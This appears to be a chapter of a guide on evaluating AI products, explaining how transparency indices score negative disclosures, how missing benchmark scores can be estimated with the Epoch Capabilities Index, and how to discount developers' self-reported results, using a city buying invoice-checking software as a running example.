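A company that writes "we don't do this" has disclosed something, so a disclosure index should arguably give it the point. In practice, whether the company gets the point varies by indicator. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, in which the index team scores AI21 Labs, shows how the rules work, and CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* adds another case.

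| Company | What it stated | Indicator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | It doesn't crawl the web itself | Crawler name and opt-out method | 1 |
| IBM | It doesn't use customers' prompts from its watsonx platform to train its Granite models | Usage data in training | 1 |
| AI21 Labs | No third party has direct access to its training data | External data access | 0 |
| AI21 Labs | Its contracts forbid it to name data suppliers or disclose what it pays them | Payment for licensed data | 1 |
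| AI21 Labs | The same statement | Sources of licensed data | 0 |

The first two indicators measure disclosure, so a company can earn the point by saying "we don't." AI21 Labs also explained which sites it excludes from web data collected by others, and the scorers mention this in their reasons. For external data access, however, a company gets the point only if it names at least one outsider who has access, so answering "no" scores zero, the same as not answering. This indicator measures a practice, so the index doesn't measure only disclosure.

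The last two rows are harder to defend. Under the written rule on payment, a contractual ban counts as an answer, but the rule on sources doesn't mention one. Yet Wan and colleagues describe a general policy of awarding the point when a contract prevents disclosure and the company is clear about the obligation. Readers would have to check each indicator's rule to know what a zero means.

If a company discloses that it doesn't know how its data workers are paid and treated, the rules give it the point for that indicator. More generally, a company can get credit for stating that it lacks some information and naming the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used. The 2024 edition already gave explicit credit for a negative answer. The rule in Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the report on IBM's Granite model, gave the data curation point to developers that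 reported doing no further curation.

A disclosure index and a capability rating can score the same negative statement differently. If Cedar's developer states that Cedar can't compare invoices with contracts, a disclosure index might give the developer a 1, while the capability is coded as absent and scores 0. If the developer has published nothing about this, the disclosure score is 0 and the capability stays unknown.

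### The argument that silence is bad news

So far, the developer's silence has counted as no evidence, but there is a serious argument that it is strong evidence of a weak product. Two economics papers from 1981 present versions of this argument: Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five developers test their systems on the same invoices, and the systems find 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the overcharges. If nobody publishes, buyers can only assume that each system is average, which is 50 percent. The developers with 90 and 70 would then gain by publishing. Once they have, buyers know that the other three systems average only 30 percent, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20 percent, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Buyers can then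 work out that the last system scored 10 percent without seeing its result. Economists call this unravelling.

If the argument applied to AI systems, an evaluator could give every undocumented capability a very low rating with a good conscience. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The developer has run the test and knows the result.
- Publishing the result costs nothing.
- Nobody can publish a false result, because buyers can check it or the penalties are severe.
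- Buyers know that the developer has a result.
- Every developer wants buyers to think its system is as capable as possible, and buyers know this.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion when a developer is silent.

A modest cost can stop the process early. Suppose that preparing a result for publication costs each developer the equivalent of 25 percentage points of reputation. The developer whose system scores 90 percent still publishes, because 90 − 25 = 65 is better than being assumed to have the average score of 50. The silent systems then average 40, so the developer with 70 also publishes, for a net value of 45. The remaining three average 30. The developer with 50 would net only 25 by publishing, so it stays silent. Buyers who assume that every silent system scores 10 percent will underrate that developer's system by 40 points.

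The last assumption has failed in the laboratory. In a simple game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right.

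This result should worry the city, which may buy an invoice system once every five years and never learn what the rejected products could do. Without that feedback, its employee will probably be too generous to the silent developers if they are hiding poor results. The experiment can't establish whether they are, because its senders all had information to disclose, whereas Cedar's developer may never have tested Cedar on an invoice.

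### Why AI developers may be silent

AI companies have many reasons for withholding information that have little to do with poor performance, and some have put them in writing. In the reports for the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google feared that details of its training data would help people poison that data, and that computing figures would reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. It also said that there was no standard method for environmental effects and that some facts about distribution and impact were difficult to measure.

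The time it takes to prepare a report also matters, and one company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

A company's stated reason for withholding information may be an excuse. Wan and colleagues observe that Anthropic and Google cite security for withholding some information but disclose enough about how they protect their models from theft to get the point for that indicator. Security evidently doesn't rule out all disclosure on sensitive subjects. Most of these explanations concern data, computing and business information, so they are only indirect evidence about why a company would leave a capability out of its documents.

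It is more helpful to look at which results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies publish evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four publish the results of pre-release risk evaluations when they release a model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a product, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. If so, the argument from silence should be strongest for capabilities that most customers ask about and every competitor advertises. It should be weak for specialised tasks such as checking invoices against contracts, which a developer may never have thought to test. For dangerous capabilities, silence may even suggest that the model has the capability, because a developer has less reason to advertise it.

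A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let π be the probability, before looking at the documents, that a system has a capability. Let *s* be the share of developers who would be silent if their system had it, and *t* the share who would be silent if it didn't. After finding nothing, the probability that the system has the capability is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)t)

The following figures are invented for illustration, and all start from a probability of 50 percent.

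| Kind of capability | Silent if the system has it (s) | Silent if it lacks it (t) | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular selling point | 20% | 100% | 17% |
| Specialised task | 90% | 100% | 47% |
| Dangerous capability | 90% | 40% | 69% |

In the first row, four in five developers whose models have the capability would have mentioned it, so silence is fairly strong evidence against it. In the second, silence barely changes the probability that the model has the capability. In the third, silence raises that probability, because many developers whose models lack the capability publish reassuring tests. Nobody has good estimates of *s* and *t* for most AI capabilities, so these percentages shouldn't go into a published rating. They are useful for checking a low score for silence, which is reasonable only if the evaluator can explain why a developer whose model had the capability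 would almost certainly have mentioned it.

Cedar's case belongs in the second row, and its rating should stay unknown. The city can make the developer's silence more informative by asking directly about the capability, because the developer would then know that a customer cares about it. If the city also offers to run the test itself on old invoices and keep the results confidential, it removes most of the cost to the developer and much of the reason for secrecy. An unanswered email could still mean that nobody read it, but a written refusal of that offer would be a good reason to drop Cedar from the shortlist.

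## Estimating an untested capability from other test results

When nobody has tested a capability and the developer doesn't answer questions about it, a rater can still try to predict the missing score from the model's other results, because AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Schools have long had a similar problem comparing pupils who sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, so a pupil with 60 percent on a hard paper can rank above one with 80 percent on an easy paper.

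### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this idea to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as *C* moves above or below *D*. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

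| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a model has scored 60 percent on WeirdML and has no score on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for *C* gives 145.4 + ln(0.6/0.4)/0.08, or about 150.5. With that capability, the expected score on ARC-AGI is 74 percent. The real index uses all of a model's scores. It also has to estimate the difficulties and slopes from the same table of scores, because nobody knows them in advance.

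Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty with Bayesian statistics, which starts with a range of possible values for each quantity and uses data to narrow it. The starting ranges are wide and flat. Benchmark scores are the only data, so being new, large or from a famous company doesn't raise a model's estimate. The result is a distribution of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the model's ECI, with a 90 percent interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two values are fixed by choice, neither has an interval. For any other model, the interval shows how uncertain its place on the scale is when measured against those two fixed points.

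A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. Scores outside that range are less informative. A score of 99 percent, for example, shows that the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, but not by how much. If a model qualifies, its scores outside the range also count toward its ECI.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took scores for 32 from external leaderboards, and took scores for the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU, from developers' reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best results. Epoch AI relies on its own runs and the leaderboards to reduce this bias.

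When preparing the data, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it keeps each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. A prediction from the index is therefore on this rescaled scale and describes the model at its highest-scoring settings, which may cost more to run than the ones a buyer would use.

### One prediction and its uncertainty

Suppose a model has an ECI of 150 and no score on ARC-AGI. The calculation is

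a(C − D) = 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966

1 / (1 + exp(−0.966)) = 0.72

The expected score is about 72 percent. If the model's 90 percent interval runs from 147 to 153, the formula gives about 58 percent at the lower end and 83 percent at the upper end. A six-point interval on the index therefore becomes a range of about 25 percentage points on the benchmark. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so the same interval gives a range of only about 53 to 65 percent.

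These ranges leave out benchmark noise, the scatter of real scores around the curve. Epoch AI estimates a noise level σ for each benchmark, and the standard deviation of the scatter at an expected score μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). The scatter is widest at 50 percent and shrinks towards 0 and 100. Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark centres on σ = 0.1. If σ were 0.1 for ARC-AGI, the standard deviation at 72 percent would be about 9 points, and the 90 percent range for the missing score, with noise included, would be roughly 50 to 90 percent. From that range, a reader could conclude that the model can probably solve at least half the puzzles, but could not rank it against a competitor that scored 65 percent.

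### How well one number predicts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the same curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with no score for about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Classical item response theory uses answers to individual questions, but they used each model's average on a whole benchmark because question-level results are unavailable for many tests. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result.

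In 10-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A cruder model, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, did about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve probably matters little.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things. A rater who used general capability to estimate a missing coding score would have underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with more data on other subjects.

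### One ability or several

Most studies find one strong general ability in benchmark scores, but they disagree about what other abilities there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor, or underlying dimension, accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The number of factors depends heavily on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding them.

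A rater cares more about whether extra factors improve the predictions. Zhu tested this on 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in a set. Zhu hid each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks for agents, one at a time, and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and a version with three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement appeared with the linear methods that fitted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average. Extra factors are worth trying, but the gain is too small to make a poor prediction good.

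Zhu's other result is a bigger concern for buyers: release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so much of what these methods predict is that newer models outperform older ones. That doesn't help a city choose among three current products. The city needs predictions that distinguish between models of the same age, which is harder, and an accuracy figure for models of all ages will overstate how well the method does this.

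### Filling in a whole table

Other researchers fill in missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks, much as a film service predicts how a viewer would rate films they haven't seen. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23 percent of the cells. Their method, BenchPress, starts from the general levels of the model and the benchmark, then adds a correction based on two factors. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. The completed table ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 84 percent of the time, and 92 percent when their true scores were at least five points apart.

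Predicting the scores of new models is a more realistic test. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only data from models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because the calculation counts the revealed scores as predictions with no error, so revealing more scores would lower the median even if the real predictions got no better.

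In another test, GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores from the results of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. Some of the difference may come from memorised leaderboards. A rater who asks a chatbot to fill a gap could therefore get an imperfectly recalled score instead of a prediction, and should check for a published source.

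A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) used a measure that gives large errors more weight. They removed whole models from several tables, revealed their scores on up to 15 chosen benchmarks and predicted the rest. On an earlier BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, their method's error was 0.91 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the usual spread of models' scores on a benchmark). In the same test, the method from *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which predicts from the correlations between benchmarks, had an error of 1.18, close to what a rater would get by always guessing the benchmark's average.

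The same two methods had errors of only 0.29 and 0.27 on a table of MMLU subjects with no gaps. In the sparse table, many models had no result on some of the 15 chosen benchmarks, so the methods had less data. Raters with incomplete documents are usually missing results too.

### Scores that are missing for a reason

Researchers can check these predictions only against published scores, which they hide and then try to predict. A rater needs to predict scores that nobody has published, and all these accuracy figures may not apply to them, depending on why the scores are missing.

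Statisticians distinguish three ways scores can be missing. Scores are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to any result, such as when a test run hits a usage limit. The confusingly named "missing at random" applies when the gaps depend only on facts the rater has recorded. For example, older models often lack scores on newer benchmarks, and a prediction can take their release dates into account. Scores are missing not at random when the gaps depend on the missing scores themselves, such as when a developer withholds a poor result.

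A rater can check for some patterns in which results are missing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked complete results. The gaps had no visible relationship to model size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those models, which was sensible for a leaderboard that runs its own tests. But no such check can rule out the third case, because that would require the missing scores.

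Estimates can be much less accurate when the gaps depend on the hidden values. Saha and colleagues tried their method on 12 ordinary datasets, on subjects such as wine quality and house prices. The average error was 0.69 when the gaps were completely random, 0.83 when they depended on other columns and 1.54 when they depended on the hidden values. Error ranges also become less reliable. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), the ranges from a standard method contained the true survey answer as often as intended in the first two cases, but only 88 percent of the time in the third. Neither test used AI benchmarks, but the problem comes from the pattern of gaps, whatever the subject.

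In the ARC-AGI example, selective publication could make the rating too high. With noise included, the prediction was 72 percent with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the developer ran the test and would have published any result above 72, an unpublished result would average about 62. If other developers also withhold low results, the benchmark looks easier than it is, and predictions for every untested model rise.

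Statistical corrections for selective reporting need information that raters seldom have. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested a well-known correction on public benchmark tables. The method estimates both a score and how likely that score is to be reported. In eight of 13 attempts, the estimate reached the most extreme value possible, a sign that the data were insufficient. The remaining estimates disagreed even on the direction of the bias. To work properly, the correction needs a factor that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, such as a conference page limit. A rater without such information should use the bounds from the previous section, which require no assumptions about why the scores are missing.

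### Unusual systems and new tasks

Prediction also works badly for specialised systems, even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A small model trained on millions of invoices might do poorly on mathematics and science tests and still find more overcharges than the best general model. Prediction can also underestimate products, because the index rates models, and a good scaffold can raise a product's performance on one task without changing any of the scores used in the prediction.

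A new kind of task has too few results to establish its difficulty and slope. Recent, hard benchmarks have a milder form of this problem because most models score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result, which would make its predictions for better models too low.

It is also hard to know beforehand which new models will be predictable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted the capabilities of models released a semester later, and the errors varied substantially between periods. In one comparison, the errors were larger for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than for three other models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the opposite, that reasoning models were easier to predict. Eight models are too few to settle whether reasoning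 models are harder to predict, and the answer may depend on how many similar models are already in the table. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, predictions for the newest models were better when the method had learned from fairly recent models than when it had only the oldest ones.

When two systems share few or no benchmarks, the method can still place them on one scale through other systems that share tests with each. The comparison then also depends on those other systems' results being comparable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that public scores for the same benchmark can come from different prompts, tools and computing budgets.

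### When an estimate may stand in a table

An estimate can go into a comparison table when its conditions resemble those in which such predictions have worked. There is no agreed standard, but the following minimum is reasonable:

- The system has at least four scores that are neither very low nor very high.
- At least 25 or so other systems have a score on the missing benchmark, including some recent ones that resemble the system.
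- Somebody has tested the method by hiding scores of similar systems, with about as many known scores as this system has.
- The rater has no particular reason to suspect that the developer withheld the result.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the amount of related data and the disagreement between several methods to estimate how far to trust each prediction. For the most trusted fifth of predictions, the median error fell from 4.6 points to 1.8.

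The status code should stay "unknown" even when the estimate is good, because nobody has tested the capability in this system. For the same reason, the estimate shouldn't count towards coverage. It belongs in a separate column or after the code, as a range, with the method and the date. The date matters because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if its own scores haven't. An entry for the earlier example might read:

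> The ARC-AGI score is unknown because we found no test result. We estimate it at 72%, with a 90% range of roughly 50% to 90%. We calculated this on 4 December 2026 from an ECI of 150 (147 to 153), assuming benchmark noise of 0.1. A test result should replace this estimate when one is available.

Totals need more care because a predicted score repeats information from the system's other scores. Ten ratings, four of them estimates, contain no more evidence than the six measured ones. An evaluator who still needs a total should report its uncertainty. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, does this by drawing many plausible sets of capabilities from the benchmark data, calculating the index for each set and combining the results. An evaluator can do the same with a total score and publish the range.

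An estimate is most useful for deciding what to test next. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a product meets an essential requirement, since a product with a prediction of 72 percent could still fail. The city can't yet estimate Cedar's score, because Alder is the only product with an independent result on the laboratory's 200 overcharges, and one result isn't enough to determine how hard the test is or how quickly scores rise with capability. Testing Cedar itself would be much less work than testing the few dozen other products needed for an estimate.

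## Weighing developer results that nobody else has tested

Cedar has no result on invoices, and Birch has only its developer's figure of 90 percent. The city can accept that figure, lower it or leave it out of the table. The choice depends on how much developers' results usually differ from those of outside testers. There is little evidence about this, because two parties seldom test the same model on the same benchmark.

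### How often a second result exists

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. For 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

That party is often an outside leaderboard, so the figure doesn't mean that 98.2 percent of results are untested claims by developers. On MMLU-Pro, 383 of the 401 models had results only from outsiders, six had results only from their developers, and 12 had both. Two-thirds of the models with a developer's score therefore also had an outside one. Developers were the only source more often on agentic benchmarks, which test longer tasks with tools (15.1 percent), than on safety benchmarks (0.8 percent). Checking invoices against contracts is more like an agentic task, so a buyer is more likely to have only the developer's results.

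Most results also lack the details needed to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they required a few more, such as the limits on each run. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. Some of these gaps may come from the way the database collects results, but a rater who relies on public records will seldom be able to repeat a developer's test exactly.

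Different organisations often report different scores for the same model. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9 percent), the scores differed by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, which is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100.

The 181 groups do not show that half of all developers' claims are wrong. They make up only 0.4 percent of the combinations in the database, and they probably favour popular models and benchmarks, which attract the most testers. Some of the disagreements are between two outside testers. The threshold also makes no allowance for chance, and two answers are worth 6.7 points on a benchmark with 30 questions. The software that matches benchmark names was right only 77.4 percent of the time in a manual check, so it may have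 grouped results from different tests. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, only 7.2 percent had a gap above the threshold, presumably because many of those pairs have no two scores on the same metric.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that only eight contained any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, while eight reran the rival models under one setup, as the Mistral 7B report did. A table in a technical report may therefore compare a developer's score from one setup with a rival's score from another. Language models classified the reports for this review, and no human has checked their work, although the models agreed fairly well on these items. Anyone can test a model with downloadable weights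 after its release, so the models in the 32 reports without third-party evaluation may have been tested since.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared how much detail developers and outsiders give about subjects such as bias and privacy. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, whereas the researchers found most outside sources by searching for those subjects. The scale also measures how fully someone described an evaluation, not whether the result was right. The interviews are more informative about motives. One person at a model developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

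### Why two tests of the same model disagree

A gap between a developer's claim and an outside result can have many causes, most of which don't involve dishonesty. Differences in prompts and test software are the most commonly suspected. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributes the difference to settings but can't tell which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt and temperature. The required answer format can also matter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15 percent on the same questions, below the 25 percent it would get by guessing, because answers in the wrong format got no credit.

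The harness, the software that runs the test, has a larger effect on long tasks. OpenAI has observed that a model may finish a task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, but never in a simpler one. An outside tester using the simpler harness could wrongly report that the model lacks the capability.

Outside testers can get very different results from one another for the same reasons. In the June 2026 database, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The highest came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks other companies' models, so outside tests don't always produce the lower number. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent, but they may have tested different sizes of the model. A rater who checks a developer's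 claim against a single outside score could find the claim accurate or badly inflated, depending on which score they used.

The number of attempts can change a score without any change in the model. Suppose Birch finds half of the overcharges every time and has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the others on any one attempt. A single attempt finds 60 percent on average. If the developer allows five attempts and counts an overcharge as found when any of them catches it, the score is

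0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.84

Both 60 and 84 percent are correct, but to reach 84 percent the city would have to run the product five times and have a clerk sort the real overcharges from the false alarms.

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case in which a score depended on both the computing budget and the model version. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics on which the next-best model solved about 2 percent. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 percent, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025). OpenAI's research chief had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" when announcing the higher figure. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the higher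 figure was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing than the one OpenAI launched.

Epoch AI's result therefore shows that the December figure was a poor guide to the product, as figures for preview versions can be, but not that it was false. Someone choosing a model in April 2025 should have used the 10 percent figure. Epoch AI has since updated FrontierMath, which now has 338 problems, so a new score isn't directly comparable with either earlier score.

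### Flaws that a second test can't reveal

A re-run has the same weaknesses as the original test. For example, the model may have seen the questions in training. In a 2024 study of two popular coding benchmarks, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data (cited in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). An outsider who runs the same problems will get the same inflated score as the developer and may conclude that the developer's claim is sound.

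Developers now acknowledge in their own announcements that models may have memorized benchmark problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote about three versions of SWE-bench. These notes are useful to a rater, but they don't give a corrected score.

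Some benchmarks are faulty. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of its tests reject correct answers, and suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the suggestion. By then the best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even a system that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3 percent. The top-scoring system may have memorised the expected answers, or some of the faults may make a task easier. The 79.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Agarwal and Jain's comparison comes from the same benchmark and needs the same caution.

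### Publishing only the best result

Developers choose which results to publish, and that choice alone can inflate a score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

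Suppose a developer tests ten versions that are all equally good, with a true score of 80. Chance moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of the ten scores would average about 84.6, and the highest of 27 would average about 86. An outsider who retests the winning version would get about 80, although nobody made a mistake or cheated on any run. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, but its published score still includes some luck. The developer can remove that luck by retesting the chosen version on fresh questions and publishing only the second score.

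A developer can also choose the benchmark. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1 percent on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra objects that the announcement did not disclose how OpenAI had built or checked the test and gave no results for other companies' models. He proposes that every published score come with an audit trail that includes how people reviewed the benchmark, its tests' unstated requirements, what its makers did to prevent leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The same applies to Birch. Its developer tested it on private invoices, so outsiders can't repeat the test unless the developer shares them.

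### Setting a discount from the developer's record

A rater who can't repeat a developer's test can still check how accurate the developer's earlier claims turned out to be. First, though, the rater should check that the current claim matches the test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. One example in the paper is GPQA, which people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. If the claim goes beyond the test, the rater should narrow the claim before adjusting the number.

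The rater then lists the developer's past claims that outsiders later tested and subtracts each claimed score from the score the outsiders measured. These figures for Birch's developer are hypothetical.

| Earlier claim | Claimed score | Outside score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 80 | −8 |
| 2 | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| 3 | 92 | 82 | −10 |
| 4 | 81 | 78 | −3 |
| 5 | 71 | 58 | −13 |
| 6 | 86 | 82 | −4 |

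The mean difference, *d*, is −6 points, and the standard deviation of the differences, *s*, is 5.4 points. For a new claim of *x* and a record of *n* past claims, the adjusted score and its range are

x + d ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table and allows for the small number of past claims. For six claims and a 90 percent range, it is 2.015. The adjusted score for Birch is 90 − 6 = 84 percent, with a range of 84 ± 11.8, or about 72 to 96 percent.

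Birch's wider range matters more here than its lower score. The shift cuts Birch's lead over Alder from nine points in the original table to three. Alder's score of 81 percent comes from 200 planted overcharges, so chance alone gives it a 90 percent range of about 76 to 86. Birch's range covers all of that, so the city can't tell which product is better.

Percentage points work poorly as a unit for scores close to 0 or 100. If Birch's developer had claimed 97 percent, the same method would give an upper limit of 103. The rater can avoid this by converting every score *p*, written as a fraction, to ln(p/(1 − p)), doing the calculation with those values and converting the results back to percentages. For Birch's 90 percent, this gives an adjusted score of 86 percent and a range of 73 to 93.

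### Where the discount can go wrong

Few developers have a long enough record. Across the industry, the June 2026 database had only 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. With the same spread of differences, a record of three claims would give Birch a range of plus or minus 18 points, and a record of two would give a range of plus or minus 42, which is too wide to be useful.

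For a short record, the rater can mix in the average difference for other developers, *D*:

(n × d + k × D) / (n + k)

Here *k* is the number of past claims a developer needs before its own record counts as much as the industry average. If *D* is −3 and *k* is 6, the shift for Birch becomes −4.5 instead of −6. A developer with no record gets the industry average. Unless there are enough data on many developers to estimate *k*, the rater has to choose it and should publish the value. The range for a developer with a short record should also reflect how much developers differ from one another.

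The list of past claims must include every claim that outsiders tested, whatever they found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 10 points and o3's was about 15, but averaging the two would make the discount much too harsh, because people write about large gaps and seldom about claims that held up. The database gives a better idea of how often results agree. In 87 of the 181 groups, the organisations' scores were within the 5 percent threshold. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and Reuel and colleagues flagged only six entries because the gap between organisations exceeded the threshold. Even a complete list has some bias, since outsiders may be more inclined to test claims they doubt.

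The discount also corrects only for problems that appeared in the earlier comparisons. If outsiders reran the developer's own benchmarks, the differences reflect settings, versions and lucky runs, but not easy or leaked questions. If Birch's developer always tests on clean invoices, its record could look excellent even though every claim overstates the performance the city will get. Differences found when outsiders tested earlier systems on new, realistic invoices would be more useful to a buyer, but they also reflect how hard those invoices were, so the rater should keep the two kinds of comparison separate.

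A developer may also become more careful or less careful after the record ends. It could even build a good record with claims that are easy to check, then exaggerate the ones that aren't. This is a reason to use recent claims about similar tasks, although that leaves even fewer claims to judge by.

### Simpler ways to treat the claim

Many raters won't have the data or the patience for this calculation. There are three common alternatives, which lead to quite different tables.

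| Treatment | Entry for Birch | Compared with Alder's 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Discount from the developer's record | 84%, range 72% to 96% | Undecided |
| Flat discount of 10 points | 80% | Slightly behind |
| Full credit with a label | 90% (unverified) | Ahead |
| Refusal to list the claim | No score | No comparison |

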